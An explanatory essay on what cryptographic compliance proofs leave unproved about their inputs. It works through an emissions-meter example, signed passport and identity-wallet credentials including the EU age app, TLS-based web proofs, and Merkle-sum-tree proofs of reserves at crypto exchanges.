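# Input authenticity: what cryptographic proofs of real-world compliance leave unproved

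## What a cryptographic proof certifies and what it takes on trust

A cryptographic proof of compliance lets one party, the prover, show another, the verifier, that confidential data obeys a rule without handing the data over. A manufacturer could use one to show a regulator that its emissions stayed under a legal limit while keeping its production figures private. Such proofs rely mainly on two techniques. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a stated relation holds for some secret data and reveals nothing else about the data. Secure computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Cryptographers worked out the basic theory of both in the 1980s. ZKProof (2022), an open initiative that writes reference material on zero-knowledge proofs, lists regulatory compliance among the applications of these proofs, with aircraft as the detailed example.

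Both techniques guarantee that a calculation is correct, but not that its inputs describe a real chimney, cargo or chip. This input-authenticity gap matters because a prover who wants to cheat has little reason to attack the mathematics, which is very hard to break, when it can enter a false number instead.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash, often 256 bits long. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued*, a lesson from an open-source privacy community, explains that the same file always gives the same hash, and that changing one letter or pixel gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files that share a hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

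A commitment fixes data now so that it can be checked later. To make a simple one, the prover appends a long random string to the data, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. The random string stops an outsider from guessing likely data, hashing each guess and looking for a match. Later, the prover reveals the data and the string, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare. If the hashes match, the verifier knows that the data has not changed since the hash was published, but the data may already have been wrong then.

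A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer uses a secret private key to produce a tag for a particular file, or in practice for the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the tag. A valid tag means that someone with access to the private key signed exactly that file. The verifier still has to find out whose key it is. On the web, certificate authorities issue certificates that tie a public key to a site's name. Data is an authenticated input when it carries a signature from a source the verifier accepts and the proof or protocol checks that signature.

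### What it means for a prover to "know" something

A zero-knowledge proof starts from a relation R, which ZKProof (2018) describes as a set of permissible pairs. One half of each pair, the instance or public statement x, is open to everybody. The other half, the witness w, is the prover's secret. In a Sudoku, to take the illustration that alinush uses in *(Defining) zero-knowledge proofs*, x is the printed puzzle, w is the completed grid, and R(x, w) is true when the grid solves the puzzle. The guarantee is then as follows:

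The verifier, who has only x, becomes convinced that the prover knows some w for which R(x, w) is true, and learns nothing else about w.

Soundness protects the verifier by ensuring that a prover with no valid witness has only a negligible chance of passing. Designers commonly set a security parameter of 128, which roughly means that cheating takes on the order of 2^128 steps. Cryptographers also require completeness, which means that an honest prover with a valid witness passes. Auditors use the same word to mean that nothing relevant is missing from the data, and this second sense is the one that causes trouble for compliance.

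Cryptographers say that a prover "knows" w if an efficient procedure, called an extractor, could compute w by running and rerunning the prover's program at will. Informally, w is somewhere in the prover's machine. This definition doesn't require knowledge in the everyday sense, such as a plant manager's knowledge that the furnace ran on Sunday.

This narrow sense is enough for many uses. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a key for RSA, a widely used signature scheme. The public instance is a large number N, the statement is that N is a valid signing key, and the witness is the pair of secret primes that multiply to N and meet some further conditions. N has only one factorisation, so arithmetic ties the witness to what the verifier cares about. The proof leaves no gap because the fact in question is mathematical, whereas emissions are a physical fact.

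### A factory and its 365 readings

Suppose a factory has a permit to emit at most 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and a meter in its chimney takes one reading a day. A competitor could infer production from the daily figures, so the factory treats them as a trade secret and offers the regulator a zero-knowledge proof instead.

The public statement x consists of the limit and a commitment C to the year's readings. The witness w is the list of readings w₁ to w₃₆₅ together with the random string used in the commitment. R(x, w) is true when three conditions hold:

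- the list and the random string hash to C;
- every reading lies between 0 and some plausible maximum, say 100 tonnes;
- w₁ + w₂ + … + w₃₆₅ ≤ 10,000.

Omitting the middle condition breaks the proof, because many proof systems calculate modulo a large prime, where a huge number behaves like a negative one. A single false reading that large could cancel months of emissions.

If the proof verifies, the regulator can be sure that the factory added the readings correctly and compared the total with the right limit. The regulator can also be sure that the factory used one fixed list of readings and cannot later claim that C referred to a different one. The regulator learns this without seeing any of the readings.

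Suppose the factory actually emits an average of 30 tonnes a day, or 10,950 tonnes a year. Its true readings fail the third condition, so soundness prevents it from making a valid proof from them. Instead, it multiplies every reading by 0.9 before committing. The altered values average 27 tonnes a day and total 9,855 tonnes. The factory commits to them and generates a proof, which the regulator's software accepts. No cryptography has been broken, because the statement it proved is true. The factory does know 365 numbers in the permitted range that match C and total no more than 10,000.

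A factory with no meter at all could also produce a valid proof from 365 zeros. Compliance differs most sharply from the RSA case here, because finding the factors of someone else's N is infeasible, while anyone can come up with 365 small numbers. The regulator learns nothing from the factory knowing such numbers until something outside the mathematics connects them to the chimney. What the numbers mean must also be established outside the mathematics, since the arithmetic goes through even if the meter logs short tons and the limit is in metric tonnes. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* describes a real mismatch of this kind, in which Lockheed Martin's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds, NASA's navigation software expected newton-seconds, and a $328 million Mars orbiter burned up.

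The commitment helps a little, depending on when the factory makes it. If the factory commits only in December, it can choose its readings after seeing the full year's total. If it has to publish a separate commitment every midnight, it must decide whether to falsify each day's readings before it knows whether it will need to, and it cannot lower them later. This restricts a factory that starts cheating late in the year, but not one that lowers every reading by a tenth from 1 January.

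Secrecy also removes a check the regulator used to have. OpenMined points out that people ordinarily judge documents by internal consistency: the photograph, birth date and address on a driving licence have to fit together, and a banknote from an office printer feels wrong. An inspector who reads 365 figures might notice that Sundays look like Mondays, or that emissions continued through a week when the plant was shut. A zero-knowledge proof hides the detail that the inspector would use. The designer can, and probably should, write some of these plausibility tests into R. But the prover must know R to make the proof, so a determined prover can invent readings that pass.

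### Secure computation and the substituted input

Secure computation has the same limit, and the theory makes it explicit. The classic case is Andrew Yao's "millionaires problem", in which two people want to learn which of them is richer without revealing anything else. *Communication Complexity and Secure Function Evaluation* (Naor and Nissim, 2018, first presented in 2001) describes the general task, in which Alice has x, Bob has y, and they want to learn f(x, y) without either learning more than the result reveals.

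To say what "secure" means, cryptographers compare the real protocol with an imaginary one that uses a perfectly trustworthy helper. Goldreich (1998), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, sets out this ideal model for two parties, one of whom may be dishonest:

1. Each party receives its input. An honest party sends that input to the helper. A dishonest one may send any other value of the same length, or send nothing.
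2. The helper computes f on whatever it has received and gives the first party its result.
3. If the first party is dishonest it may now tell the helper to stop, in which case the second party gets nothing. Otherwise the second party gets its result too.

A real protocol is secure if a dishonest party can achieve only what it could have achieved with the helper. More precisely, for every efficient attacker on the real protocol, there must be an efficient attacker in the ideal model such that no efficient test can tell the two joint outcomes apart. The definition therefore allows everything the ideal model allows, including false inputs. If Alice's true wealth is x and she sends x′, the protocol delivers f(x′, y) and fully meets its specification.

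Goldreich notes that no protocol can prevent a party from refusing to take part, substituting its input, or quitting early. Where parties may be malicious, he writes, "there is no way to talk of the correct input to the protocol". The guarantee does restrict Alice in one way, since she has to choose x′ without knowing Bob's y. That restriction is valuable in an auction, but it is no obstacle to a factory that only wants to come in under a published limit.

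The standard method for preventing cheating in a protocol also leaves each party free to choose its input. In the version Naor and Nissim describe, each party first commits to its input and its random bits. After every message, it proves in zero knowledge that the message follows from those commitments and the rules of the protocol. This forces the party to follow the protocol using the input it committed to, but enforcement begins only after it has chosen that input.

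Suppose ten factories share a regional cap of 100,000 tonnes and use such a protocol to add up their emissions. Their true total is 105,000 tonnes, but one factory enters 5,000 instead of 15,000. All ten receive a total of 95,000, which is the correct sum of the inputs but wrongly puts the region under its cap. Because the protocol keeps each input private, the other nine cannot see whose figure looks odd.

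Goldreich adds in a footnote that the problem disappears if the parties can verify each other's local inputs. A dishonest party can then only join with its correct input or stay away. This is much better for a verifier, who can detect a refusal to take part but not a false number. A protocol can verify an input by checking a signature on it, but someone must first be able to sign the true value.

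### Input verification and the oracle problem

Other fields have their own names for this gap. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) treats it as part of the broader design problem of controlling who can know what, when, and what they can do with the knowledge. The paper divides that problem into input privacy, output privacy, input verification, output verification and flow governance, which concerns who may change the rules. Input verification means being able to check that information comes from entities you trust, while output verification means being able to check how it was processed. The factory's zero-knowledge proof provides strong input privacy and output verification but no input verification.

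The definition concerns the source of the information. Trask and colleagues compare it to posting a letter, where the envelope provides input privacy and the signature provides input verification. Verifying the source is enough for some kinds of information. One of their examples is voting, where each voter can check that the tally includes their vote. A vote is whatever the voter says it is, so once the election authority knows that it came from an eligible voter, there is no further fact to check. The same holds for an order to a bank. An emissions reading, however, reports something that happened independently of the signer, who can be mistaken or lying.

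Their discussion of credit scoring shows how easily the two cases are confused. They suggest that lenders could take data directly from consumers, with less opportunity for tampering, because any modification would invalidate the signature. But this only applies to changes made after signing. If a consumer overstates her income and then signs, the signature is still valid.

They also argue that a system that uses smart meters to study household electricity use would probably not need input verification, since no party has an incentive to corrupt the data. This seems right for the use they describe, in which an energy company looks for ways to reduce waste. But once a reading determines a bill or a fine, the household has a reason to want it lower. Compliance proofs are meant for situations where the result has consequences, so a designer can rarely omit input verification for this reason.

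Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, apply the framework to AI oversight. They keep the definition of input verification and add an "edit problem", in which the recipient cannot tell whether whoever stored the information altered it before passing it on. Signatures work well against changes made after signing. Both papers also list zero-knowledge proofs among the tools for input verification, which can mislead a newcomer. In their example, a drinker proves to a barman that she is over the legal age without showing her date of birth. The proof works because an authority had already vouched for that date, and the cryptography only lets her use that assurance without revealing the private details.

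In its lesson on the same framework, OpenMined is more candid about where the trust comes from. It describes a researcher facing 635 owners of private datasets who all claim to have data on breast cancer. Forty are well-known hospitals, which can prove who they are with a signature and have reputations to lose. The other 595 owners' signatures would also verify, but she would learn very little from them. OpenMined concludes that "you cannot invent trust out of nowhere," although a community can spread a small amount of it further through reviews and endorsements.

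The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, gives a similar caution about its format for digitally signed credentials such as licences and diplomas. Its *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) states that the verifiability of a credential "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". The format belongs to a family of specifications, all but two of which had become formal web standards by May 2025, according to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025).

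Blockchain developers call this gap the oracle problem. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and a smart contract is a program that runs on it. Every computer has to be able to rerun the program and get the same result, so the program cannot look up whether a shipment arrived. An outside party, called the oracle, has to record the arrival on the ledger. After that, nobody can alter the entry undetected, and the contract will release a payment based on it even if there was no shipment. Developers can require several oracles to agree, which protects against one dishonest oracle but not against a false source that they all copy.

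### Six questions for any proof of compliance

The factory's regulator could require a meter that signs its own readings and have the proof check the signatures. This would be a real improvement, but the meter could still sign wrong readings. Schneier on Security classes the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crash of 2018 as a failure of input integrity, because faulty sensor data led the flight-control system to push the nose down repeatedly. A signature on that data would still have verified. The article recommends signed sensor data, but also diverse input channels, so that one source can expose an error in another.

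Tracing a reading back from the proof to the chimney produces six questions, and they apply to any other proof about the physical world.

1. Who vouches for the data? If the factory's own staff type in the readings, everything rests on the word of the party under examination. A signature from a testing laboratory moves the trust to someone else, who should be able to find out the true figure and have little to gain from a false one.

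2. Could someone misuse the signing key? A thief might copy it. The meter might also be a signing oracle, a device that keeps its key secret but can be made to sign data it should not (the name has no connection with the oracles of blockchains). Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about its own identity and the software it is running, is one attempt at an answer.

3. Did the sensor measure the real thing? Diluted gas at the probe gives a low reading, and so can signal injection, which is physical interference that makes a sensor report a false value before the device digitises or signs it. The signature is then genuine and the reading false.

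4. Is it the right object, person or place? The meter may be in perfect order and sitting in the chimney of a cleaner plant. For people the corresponding evidence is holder binding, which shows that whoever presents a credential is the person to whom the authority issued it.

5. Is anything missing? The factory may have a second chimney without a meter. Adding up 365 readings cannot reveal a source that never produced one. This is completeness in the auditors' sense.

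6. Was the watch unbroken? The regulator may have inspected and sealed the meter in January, and someone may have opened it in June. Nuclear inspectors use the term continuity of knowledge for an unbroken record that a monitored object or site has not changed between inspections.

A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another. If the regulator thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the factory has an unmetered chimney, a proof system that would take 2^128 steps to cheat does not lower that chance. The answers also affect each other. Replacing the typist with a signing meter improves the answer to the first question but makes the second urgent, because there is now a key worth misusing. A factory that means to cheat needs only one weak answer out of the six, and it probably knows its own chimneys better than the regulator does.

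## Using data that an authority has already signed

To stop a prover from making up its inputs, a verifier can name a signer in advance and reject any proof that does not check that signer's signature. The factory would then need 365 readings signed by its meter, and 365 zeros typed in by the plant manager would fail. The approach is most attractive where signed data already exists, as with passports and driving licences, because the issuing office does not have to change anything or even know about the proof.

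### Checking a signature on hidden data

*ADSNARK*, by Backes, Barbosa and colleagues, describes this arrangement with three parties. A source records values and signs each one together with a public label, such as a date. The prover stores the signed values and later computes a result from them. The verifier sees the result, the labels and a proof, but not the values. The source does not have to know in advance what the prover will compute, so an energy company can change its tariff without modifying the meters that sign the readings.

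The labels prevent the factory from substituting one signed reading for another. If the meter signed only "27 tonnes", the factory could enter the reading from its best day 365 times.

The obvious construction adds the signatures to the relation. The prover shows that it knows readings x₁ to xₙ, signatures σ₁ to σₙ and any further secret data w such that R(x, w) holds and every σᵢ is a valid signature on xᵢ at position i. Only the number of readings and the source's public key are public. A factory that multiplies its readings by 0.9 can no longer make a proof, because it would have to forge the meter's signatures on the altered values.

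This construction is sound but requires a lot of computation. The proof system turns the computation being proved into a circuit of additions and multiplications, and the prover's work grows with the number of multiplications. Backes and colleagues estimate that checking one signature is likely to take significantly more than a thousand multiplications, and a household electricity meter produces about a thousand readings a month.

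Their alternative replaces the signatures with tags that can be added together, so that the tags on two values yield a valid tag on the sum. In the proof system they start from, the verifier computes a weighted sum of the public inputs. In ADSNARK the inputs are hidden, so the prover computes this sum and uses the combined tag to show that only authenticated values went into it. The circuit then contains no signature checks at all. They compared the two approaches on a computation with 1,000 authenticated inputs and 50,000 multiplications:

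| | Signature checks in the circuit | ADSNARK |
|---|---|---|
| One-off key generation | 299 s | 16 s |
| Making the proof | 491 s | 20 s |
| Prover's key file | 319 MB | 16 MB |
| Checking the proof | 0.062 s | 0.61 s |
| Size of the proof | 0.3 KB | 126 KB |

A verifier that holds the source's secret key can get a 0.4 KB proof and check it in 0.035 seconds, but anyone with that key could also forge readings. This may be acceptable for a utility that owns the meter, but much less so for a regulator that has to convince a court. A designer who controls the meter could more simply have it sign one hash of the whole month's readings, so that the circuit needs one signature check plus the hashing.

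Backes and colleagues also suggest using the technique for financial audits. The official bookkeeper signs the accounts, and the company proves figures to the auditor without opening its books. According to the paper, this transfers responsibility for any wrongdoing to the bookkeeper. That has legal value, but the bookkeeper may be on the company's payroll, in which case the auditor can hold someone responsible but still has no independent source for the figures.

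Secure computation can also require signed inputs. *Efficiently Enforcing Input Validity in Secure Two-party Computation* (Katz, Malozemoff and Wang, 2016) considers functions that two parties compute only if each input passes a public test, such as carrying a third party's signature. Many secure two-party protocols use garbled circuits, in which one party prepares a scrambled version of the computation and the other runs it. To check that the circuit is not rigged, the second party receives many copies, opens some for inspection and runs the others. Reducing the chance of undetected cheating to 2^−ρ multiplies both communication and computation by about ρ, so a chance of about one in a trillion (ρ = 40) requires about forty times the work. A signature check inside the circuit would normally add to the work in every copy, but the paper shows that a protocol can reduce this overhead for functions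 of this form.

In *Enforcing Input Correctness via Certification in Garbled Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Blanton and Bayatbabolghani (2017) have an authority certify each user's data before it enters the computation. They present this as going beyond the standard security model, which lets a malicious party choose any input. If a many-party version were used for the ten factories under the regional cap, the factory that entered 5,000 tonnes would have to enter its certified 15,000 or drop out.

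### Proving age from a passport chip

Passport chips follow a standard from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, and store their contents in numbered data groups. Group 1 repeats the machine-readable text printed in the passport, including the date of birth, and group 2 holds the photograph. Another file contains a list of the groups' hashes and the issuing state's signature on that list. Suppose a website's operator wants to check whether a visitor is at least 18 on 7 October 2026.

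1. The visitor's phone reads the chip, using details printed inside the passport to unlock it. The files it reads become the witness.
2. The proof hashes group 1 and compares the result with the entry in the signed list. Each group has its own hash, so the photograph can stay out of the computation.
3. The proof checks the signature on the list against a document-signing key. It then checks the certificate in which the state's root key vouches for that document-signing key. The website publishes the root keys it accepts. If the proof shows only that the right one is somewhere among them, it hides the visitor's nationality as well.
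4. The proof compares the dates. Written as a single number, 7 October 2008 is 20081007. Adding 180000 gives 20261007, and the visitor is old enough if the sum is no larger than today's date in the same form. The proof should also check that the passport has not expired.
5. The website receives a single bit, yes or no, and a proof that the bit is correct.

Small choices in step 4 can go wrong without anyone noticing. The machine-readable text gives the year of birth in two digits, so the circuit needs a rule for whether "21" means 1921 or 2021. A rule that picks the most recent possible year would treat a 105-year-old visitor as a five-year-old. Step 3 is laborious because states use different signature algorithms and the builder has to support each one.

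Using signed data is attractive because no passport office has to cooperate. Anonymous credential designs often assume an authority willing to hold signing keys, check people's details and run sophisticated cryptographic protocols. *zk-creds*, a toolkit based on general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs, is intended to avoid tying the system to any particular issuer.

### Identity wallets and Longfellow

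A digital identity wallet is a phone app that stores signed documents. Lehmann (2026), in *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials*, explains how the European version works. The issuer commits to each attribute separately by hashing it with a random string, then signs the list of hashes together with a public key that belongs to the phone. To show one attribute, the holder reveals it and its random string, and the other attributes stay hidden. But the issuer's signature and the phone's public key are the same at every presentation, so two websites that compare records can recognise the same visitor.

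Google's Longfellow scheme hides both. The phone proves that it has an issuer's signature on a list of hashes, that one of the hashes matches the required attribute, and that the phone's key has signed a random number the website just sent. The scheme checks the signatures inside the proof, which Backes and colleagues found took too much computation for a thousand readings. A wallet has to check only a couple, and proof systems have also improved. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes the approach as rather theoretical in general but says that recent advances have made it practical with standard signatures.

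*ZK Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2025) gives the design constraints for Longfellow. The prover is a phone and the verifier is a large website, so Frigo and shelat aimed for about 1 MB of code and data and under half a gigabyte of memory on the phone, and did not insist on short proofs. They also ruled out any setup that needs a trusted party and kept the existing document formats.

*crescent longfellow showdown* (2025) says the first Longfellow paper reported 1.17 seconds to make a proof and 0.68 seconds to check it on a Pixel 6 phone. Microsoft's rival scheme, Crescent, needs a one-off preparation for each driving licence, which took 140 seconds and 1.1 GB on a workstation. In *Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones*, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026) put Longfellow at about 500 milliseconds and 300 KB, which they consider adequate for occasional use online but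 too slow and bulky for tapping a phone on a reader.

The complexity of these circuits is itself a risk. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Longfellow in August 2025 and found 13 issues, two of them of high severity (*Google Longfellow*, 2025). One allowed a prover to bypass the check on a document's attributes, which connects "over 18" to the issuer's signature. With an error like this, the proof no longer guarantees that the input is authentic, even though the signature scheme is secure and the issuer is honest.

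### Is the holder the right person?

The passport proof shows that the phone has data a state signed about some adult, but not that this adult is using the phone. A hotel or an identity-checking company that has read the chip has all the data needed to produce the proof, and so does a child who copied the file from a parent's phone. There are four common ways to supply the missing evidence, which is called holder binding.

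| Evidence | What it adds | Cost in privacy | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passport chip's own key | The passport is in use now | Small, if the proof hides the chip's public key | A child borrows a parent's passport |
| A key in the phone's secure hardware | The enrolled phone is taking part | An issuer has to enrol the phone, and an unhidden key identifies it everywhere | The owner lends the phone or answers requests for other people |
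| A face match | A face resembling the photograph was before the camera | Some software has to process a face | Someone feeds in false video, or alters the software that does the matching |
| A repeated check | The holder passed recently | More contact with issuers | The account changes hands between checks |

Many passport chips hold a private key that never leaves the chip, with the matching public key in one of the signed data groups. The website sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the proof checks the signature. A copied file is then useless without the passport. However, users would have to fetch the passport for every proof, and some passports lack such a key.

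A phone is easier to keep at hand, but a passport office does not know the phone's key, so a second issuer must check the passport and sign a new credential containing that key. The proof also needs more data and computation, because the secure hardware in today's phones can produce only one standard type of signature, which does not fit well with efficient anonymous credentials. Lehmann and Zacharakis reduce the extra proof to 1.46 KB, and it takes 344 milliseconds to make and 54 to check. Their most conservative version uses simpler cryptography and takes 172 KB.

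None of this prevents people from lending their phones. Dnews' *Κενά ασφαλείας στην εφαρμογή της ΕΕ για έλεγχο ηλικίας στα social media* quotes the cryptographer Olivier Blazy, who gives the example of proving that he is over 18 and then handing his unlocked phone to his nephew. The phone will sign for anyone who can unlock it. Its owner could also rent out remote access, using the phone to answer age checks for strangers. Lehmann and Zacharakis point out that anonymity makes sharing a more serious problem. If proofs are unlinkable, a website cannot distinguish 5,000 adults from one adult's phone answering for 5,000 children.

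A face match addresses lending more directly. If it runs on a server, somebody receives an image of the user's face. If it runs on the phone, the verifier has to trust software on a device the user controls, which requires attestation of the phone. The match also shows only who was present at the time of the check. A website that checks age only when an account opens will still treat the account as an adult's after its owner sells it to a fifteen-year-old.

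Repeating the check shortens this period but creates more contact with issuers. *Technical issues with Age Attestation that make it a bad idea* (Babenhauserheide, 2026), a critical reading of the specification for the EU's age-verification system, notes that users need new attestations every three months and that each is meant for a single use. Babenhauserheide objects that a provider could update identifying data about the device at each renewal, and that enforcing single use means checking with a server whether someone has already used the attestation. A website that wanted to catch sold accounts would have to ask for fresh proofs long after registration, and someone with a borrowed phone could still pass.

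### The EU's age app and wallets in 2026

TechRadar's *L’appli européenne de vérification d’âge devait protéger votre vie privée* reports that the European Commission announced on 15 April 2026 that its age-verification app was "technically ready". The Commission invited member states to base national apps on it. Philenews' *Προβλήματα ασφάλειας στο ευρωπαϊκό Kids Wallet* puts the funding at about €4 million. A user scans a passport or identity card, or presents a code from a bank or school, and then scans their face. The app obtains an age credential and can then send websites a yes or no.

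The most serious criticism concerns how the issuer decides to sign that credential. *The EU's Age Verification Fix Creates More Problems Than it Solves* (Soares, 2026) reports an analysis by Dibran Mulder, chief technology officer at Caesar Groep. He found that the passport check and the face match run entirely on the user's phone and that the issuer accepts the result. A user who alters the app's data can therefore submit a false birth date and receive a valid credential. Checking the state signature on the passport chip would expose the false date, but the issuer cannot tell whether anyone checked it.

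The issuer could stop users from inventing a birth date by demanding either the signed passport data, which would reveal the user's identity to the issuer, or a zero-knowledge proof like the one above. Neither would show that the face scan took place.

Other tests concerned the phone. Dnews reports that within hours of the announcement, the security consultant Paul Moore found sensitive data stored without protection and claimed to have broken the app in under two minutes. Baptiste Robert, a French hacker, confirmed many of the problems and said that an intruder could get past the PIN or fingerprint lock. The Commission replied that the researchers had examined an old demonstration version and that it had fixed the flaw. Moore and Blazy said they had used the latest published code. The Commission released a new version on 17 April, and Moore published a second bypass on 23 April, according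 to TechRadar. In August, *Επαλήθευση ηλικίας στην ΕΕ* (Amprazis, 2026) reported a researcher's claim to have bypassed the app twice, which may refer to the same two tests.

Individuals carried out these demonstrations on code that a Commission spokesman still called a demo, so the results provide little evidence of how many children would get past a finished product. Encrypting the stored data would address some of the problems these individuals found, but not Mulder's objection to where the check happens.

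Lehmann notes that every EU member state has to provide a wider identity wallet by the end of 2026. The law requires that uses of a wallet be unlinkable. The current design gives each user a batch of single-use credentials with different keys, so that websites cannot link visits by comparing records. A website and the issuer can still link visits by working together, and Lehmann concludes that the design does not meet the requirement. She attributes the absence of anonymous credentials to missing standards and the limits of phone hardware. Babenhauserheide observes that the specification for the age system says only that providers "should" use zero-knowledge proofs, so they are free not to.

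This makes little difference to input authenticity, because a website that receives a single-use credential checks the same issuer's signature that a zero-knowledge proof would check without revealing it. But the user loses privacy, because the issuer and the website can reconstruct where the credential was used.

### Proving what a website said

Much useful data carries no lasting signature. A bank's website sends a customer's balance over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, but the bank signs only the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. The bank and the customer's browser then share the secret keys that authenticate the data. The browser can verify that the balance came from the bank, but a third party can't, because the customer could have used the same keys to forge the page.

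DECO, a protocol from researchers at Cornell Tech, and TLSNotary, an open-source project, solve this by bringing the verifier into the session. The customer and the verifier each hold part of the browser's key material, and they use secure computation for the steps that need both parts. The customer must commit to the bank's encrypted reply before receiving the verifier's part, and so cannot alter the reply once they have the full key. The customer can then reveal one line of the page, or prove in zero knowledge that the balance exceeds some amount. The bank sees an ordinary connection and does not need to cooperate.

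If a separate notary acts as the verifier and signs the result for other people, those people have to trust that the notary and the customer did not collude. Even with an honest notary, the proof establishes only that a server with the bank's certificate sent those words in that session. It doesn't show how the server got the information, which matters more here than the server's identity. The balance may include money borrowed for the afternoon, and a social network's server will report a date of birth that the user typed in the day before.

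### A true signature on a false record

Government records can also be wrong when they are signed. Authorities often register 1 January as the birthday of a refugee who arrives without papers. A clerk can mistype a year or take a bribe, and an applicant can use somebody else's birth certificate to get a genuine passport. The state signs these records with the same key as the correct ones, so the age proof and the chip's authentication will both succeed.

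The signature on a passport already in circulation stays valid after the register is corrected. The verifier therefore needs a way to learn that the issuer has withdrawn the document. In a zero-knowledge system, the prover has to show that the hidden document is not on the list of withdrawn ones. Babenhauserheide complains that the EU age specification has postponed revocation.

Birth dates are fairly safe from deliberate falsification, since most parents aren't thinking about website age checks when they register a baby. Old records can become less safe as people find new uses for them, because each new use makes a false entry more useful to someone. If a proof hides which office issued a passport, the verifier cannot notice when a suspicious number of its visitors hold passports from the same office.

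## Showing that nothing was left out: proof of reserves at crypto exchanges

Signatures cannot show that the prover withheld a record or never made one, so they cannot detect the factory's second, unmetered chimney. Showing that nothing was left out, which auditors call completeness, requires separate evidence.

The best-documented attempts to show that nothing was left out come from cryptocurrency exchanges, companies where customers buy, sell and store digital coins such as bitcoin. An exchange that has lost or spent its customers' coins can hide the loss by understating what it owes. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) points out that an exchange can leave accounts out of its calculation and still produce a mathematically valid proof.

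### Assets and liabilities

Here, an exchange is solvent if the coins it holds cover the balances it owes its customers. The industry usually calls a proof of this a "proof of reserves", although the proof must also account for what the exchange owes.

The proof of assets relies on the blockchain, which records how many coins each address holds. Anyone can look up an address, but only someone with its private key can spend from it. An exchange can therefore publish its addresses and prove that it controls them by signing a fresh message with each key or by moving the coins. In 2011, Mt. Gox moved more than 420,000 bitcoins, then worth over $7 million, to reassure sceptical customers. It never repeated the demonstration and later collapsed after losing over $450 million of customers' assets (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, *Provisions*, 2015).

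The proof of liabilities is harder, because only the exchange has the full list of customers. In 2013 the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell proposed a structure, now called a Merkle sum tree, that lets each customer check one entry:

1. The exchange gives each customer a leaf. It holds the customer's balance and a hash of that balance, the customer's ID and a random string.
2. The exchange joins the leaves in pairs. Each parent holds the sum of its two children's balances, and a hash of that sum together with the children's hashes.
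3. The exchange repeats this until one node remains. This root contains the total owed to all customers, and the exchange publishes it.
4. A customer who wants to check receives her random string and the neighbouring node at each level. She recomputes the sums and hashes up to the top and compares the result with the published root.

With a million customers, she needs only about 20 neighbouring nodes.

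Suppose an exchange owes Ana 40 coins, Ben 30 and Carla 30, and records these balances in a tree with four leaves, the last one empty. The parent node of Ana's and Ben's leaves holds 70, the parent node of Carla's leaf holds 30, and the root holds 100. Ana receives Ben's leaf and Carla's parent node, adds 40 + 30 + 30, and gets the published total.

### Ways to shrink the total

Now suppose the exchange has only 50 coins. It fills the empty leaf with a fake customer whose balance is −50. The parent of Carla's leaf now holds −20 and the root holds 50. Ana adds 40 + 30 − 20 and gets 50, and her hashes match too. Ben's and Carla's sums also equal 50. All three balances appear correctly in the tree, but the exchange has halved its published debt.

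In this open version, Ana's software could reject any negative number among the nodes she receives, but only if it checks for one. A scheme that hides balances for privacy makes that check impossible, so every leaf needs a range proof, which shows in zero knowledge that a hidden number lies between two limits. The factory's proof needed the same condition on its readings.

Maxwell's design had another flaw, which an exchange could exploit without negative numbers. A parent's hash covers the sum of the two balances below it but not the individual balances. Suppose Ana has 40 and Ben has 30. The exchange could publish a total of 40, tell Ana that everyone else has nothing, and tell Ben that the others have 10 between them. Both would find that their sums and hashes match. An exchange could therefore report a total as low as its largest single account and still pass these checks. Including each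 child's sum separately in the parent's hash fixes the flaw.

*Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) found that several high-profile exchanges had made simpler mistakes in implementing liability proofs. Some involved weak hashing, such as cutting hashes down to 8 bytes. Finding two inputs that share an 8-byte hash takes roughly four billion attempts, which one computer can easily make, and an exchange could then assign two customers to the same leaf and count one balance for both. Failing to make customer IDs unique has a similar effect when two customers have equal balances. Other mistakes concerned where an exchange publicly posts its root. Unless all customers look at the same posting, the exchange can show different trees to different people.

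### Provisions and its successors

A sum tree publishes the total of the exchange's customer balances and shows each customer some information about the balances of neighbouring accounts in the tree, while Maxwell's proof of assets reveals the exchange's addresses. Kraken, a large exchange, gave privacy as a reason for using a trusted auditor instead. Dagher and colleagues designed Provisions to remove that objection.

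Their scheme uses commitments that can be added together while still sealed. To commit to a balance x, the exchange picks a random number r and publishes g^x · h^r, where g and h are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum:

(g^40 · h^r₁) × (g^30 · h^r₂) = g^70 · h^(r₁ + r₂)

The exchange publishes a commitment to each customer's balance, and each customer checks her own. It also commits to each binary digit of every balance and proves that the balance fits in 51 digits, which is enough for any amount of bitcoin that could exist. The commitments use modular arithmetic, in which −50 becomes an enormous number that doesn't fit in 51 digits. Multiplying all the balance commitments together gives a commitment to the exchange's total liabilities.

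To prove its assets, the exchange takes a long list of addresses from the blockchain, most of which belong to other people. It proves that a second sealed total equals the coins held at the listed addresses whose private keys it knows, without revealing which addresses those are. Finally, it proves that the two totals are equal, or that assets exceed liabilities. With two million customers, the computation took a few hours on one machine and produced a proof of under 20 GB. Each customer's check took less than 10 milliseconds.

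Exchanges later turned to newer zero-knowledge systems with more compact proofs. *PoRv2*, by the security firm OtterSec, describes a version in which one proof covers a batch of 512 accounts, another proof checks eight such batches, and so on up the tree. Each added layer multiplies the capacity by eight, so six layers can cover more than 16 million accounts.

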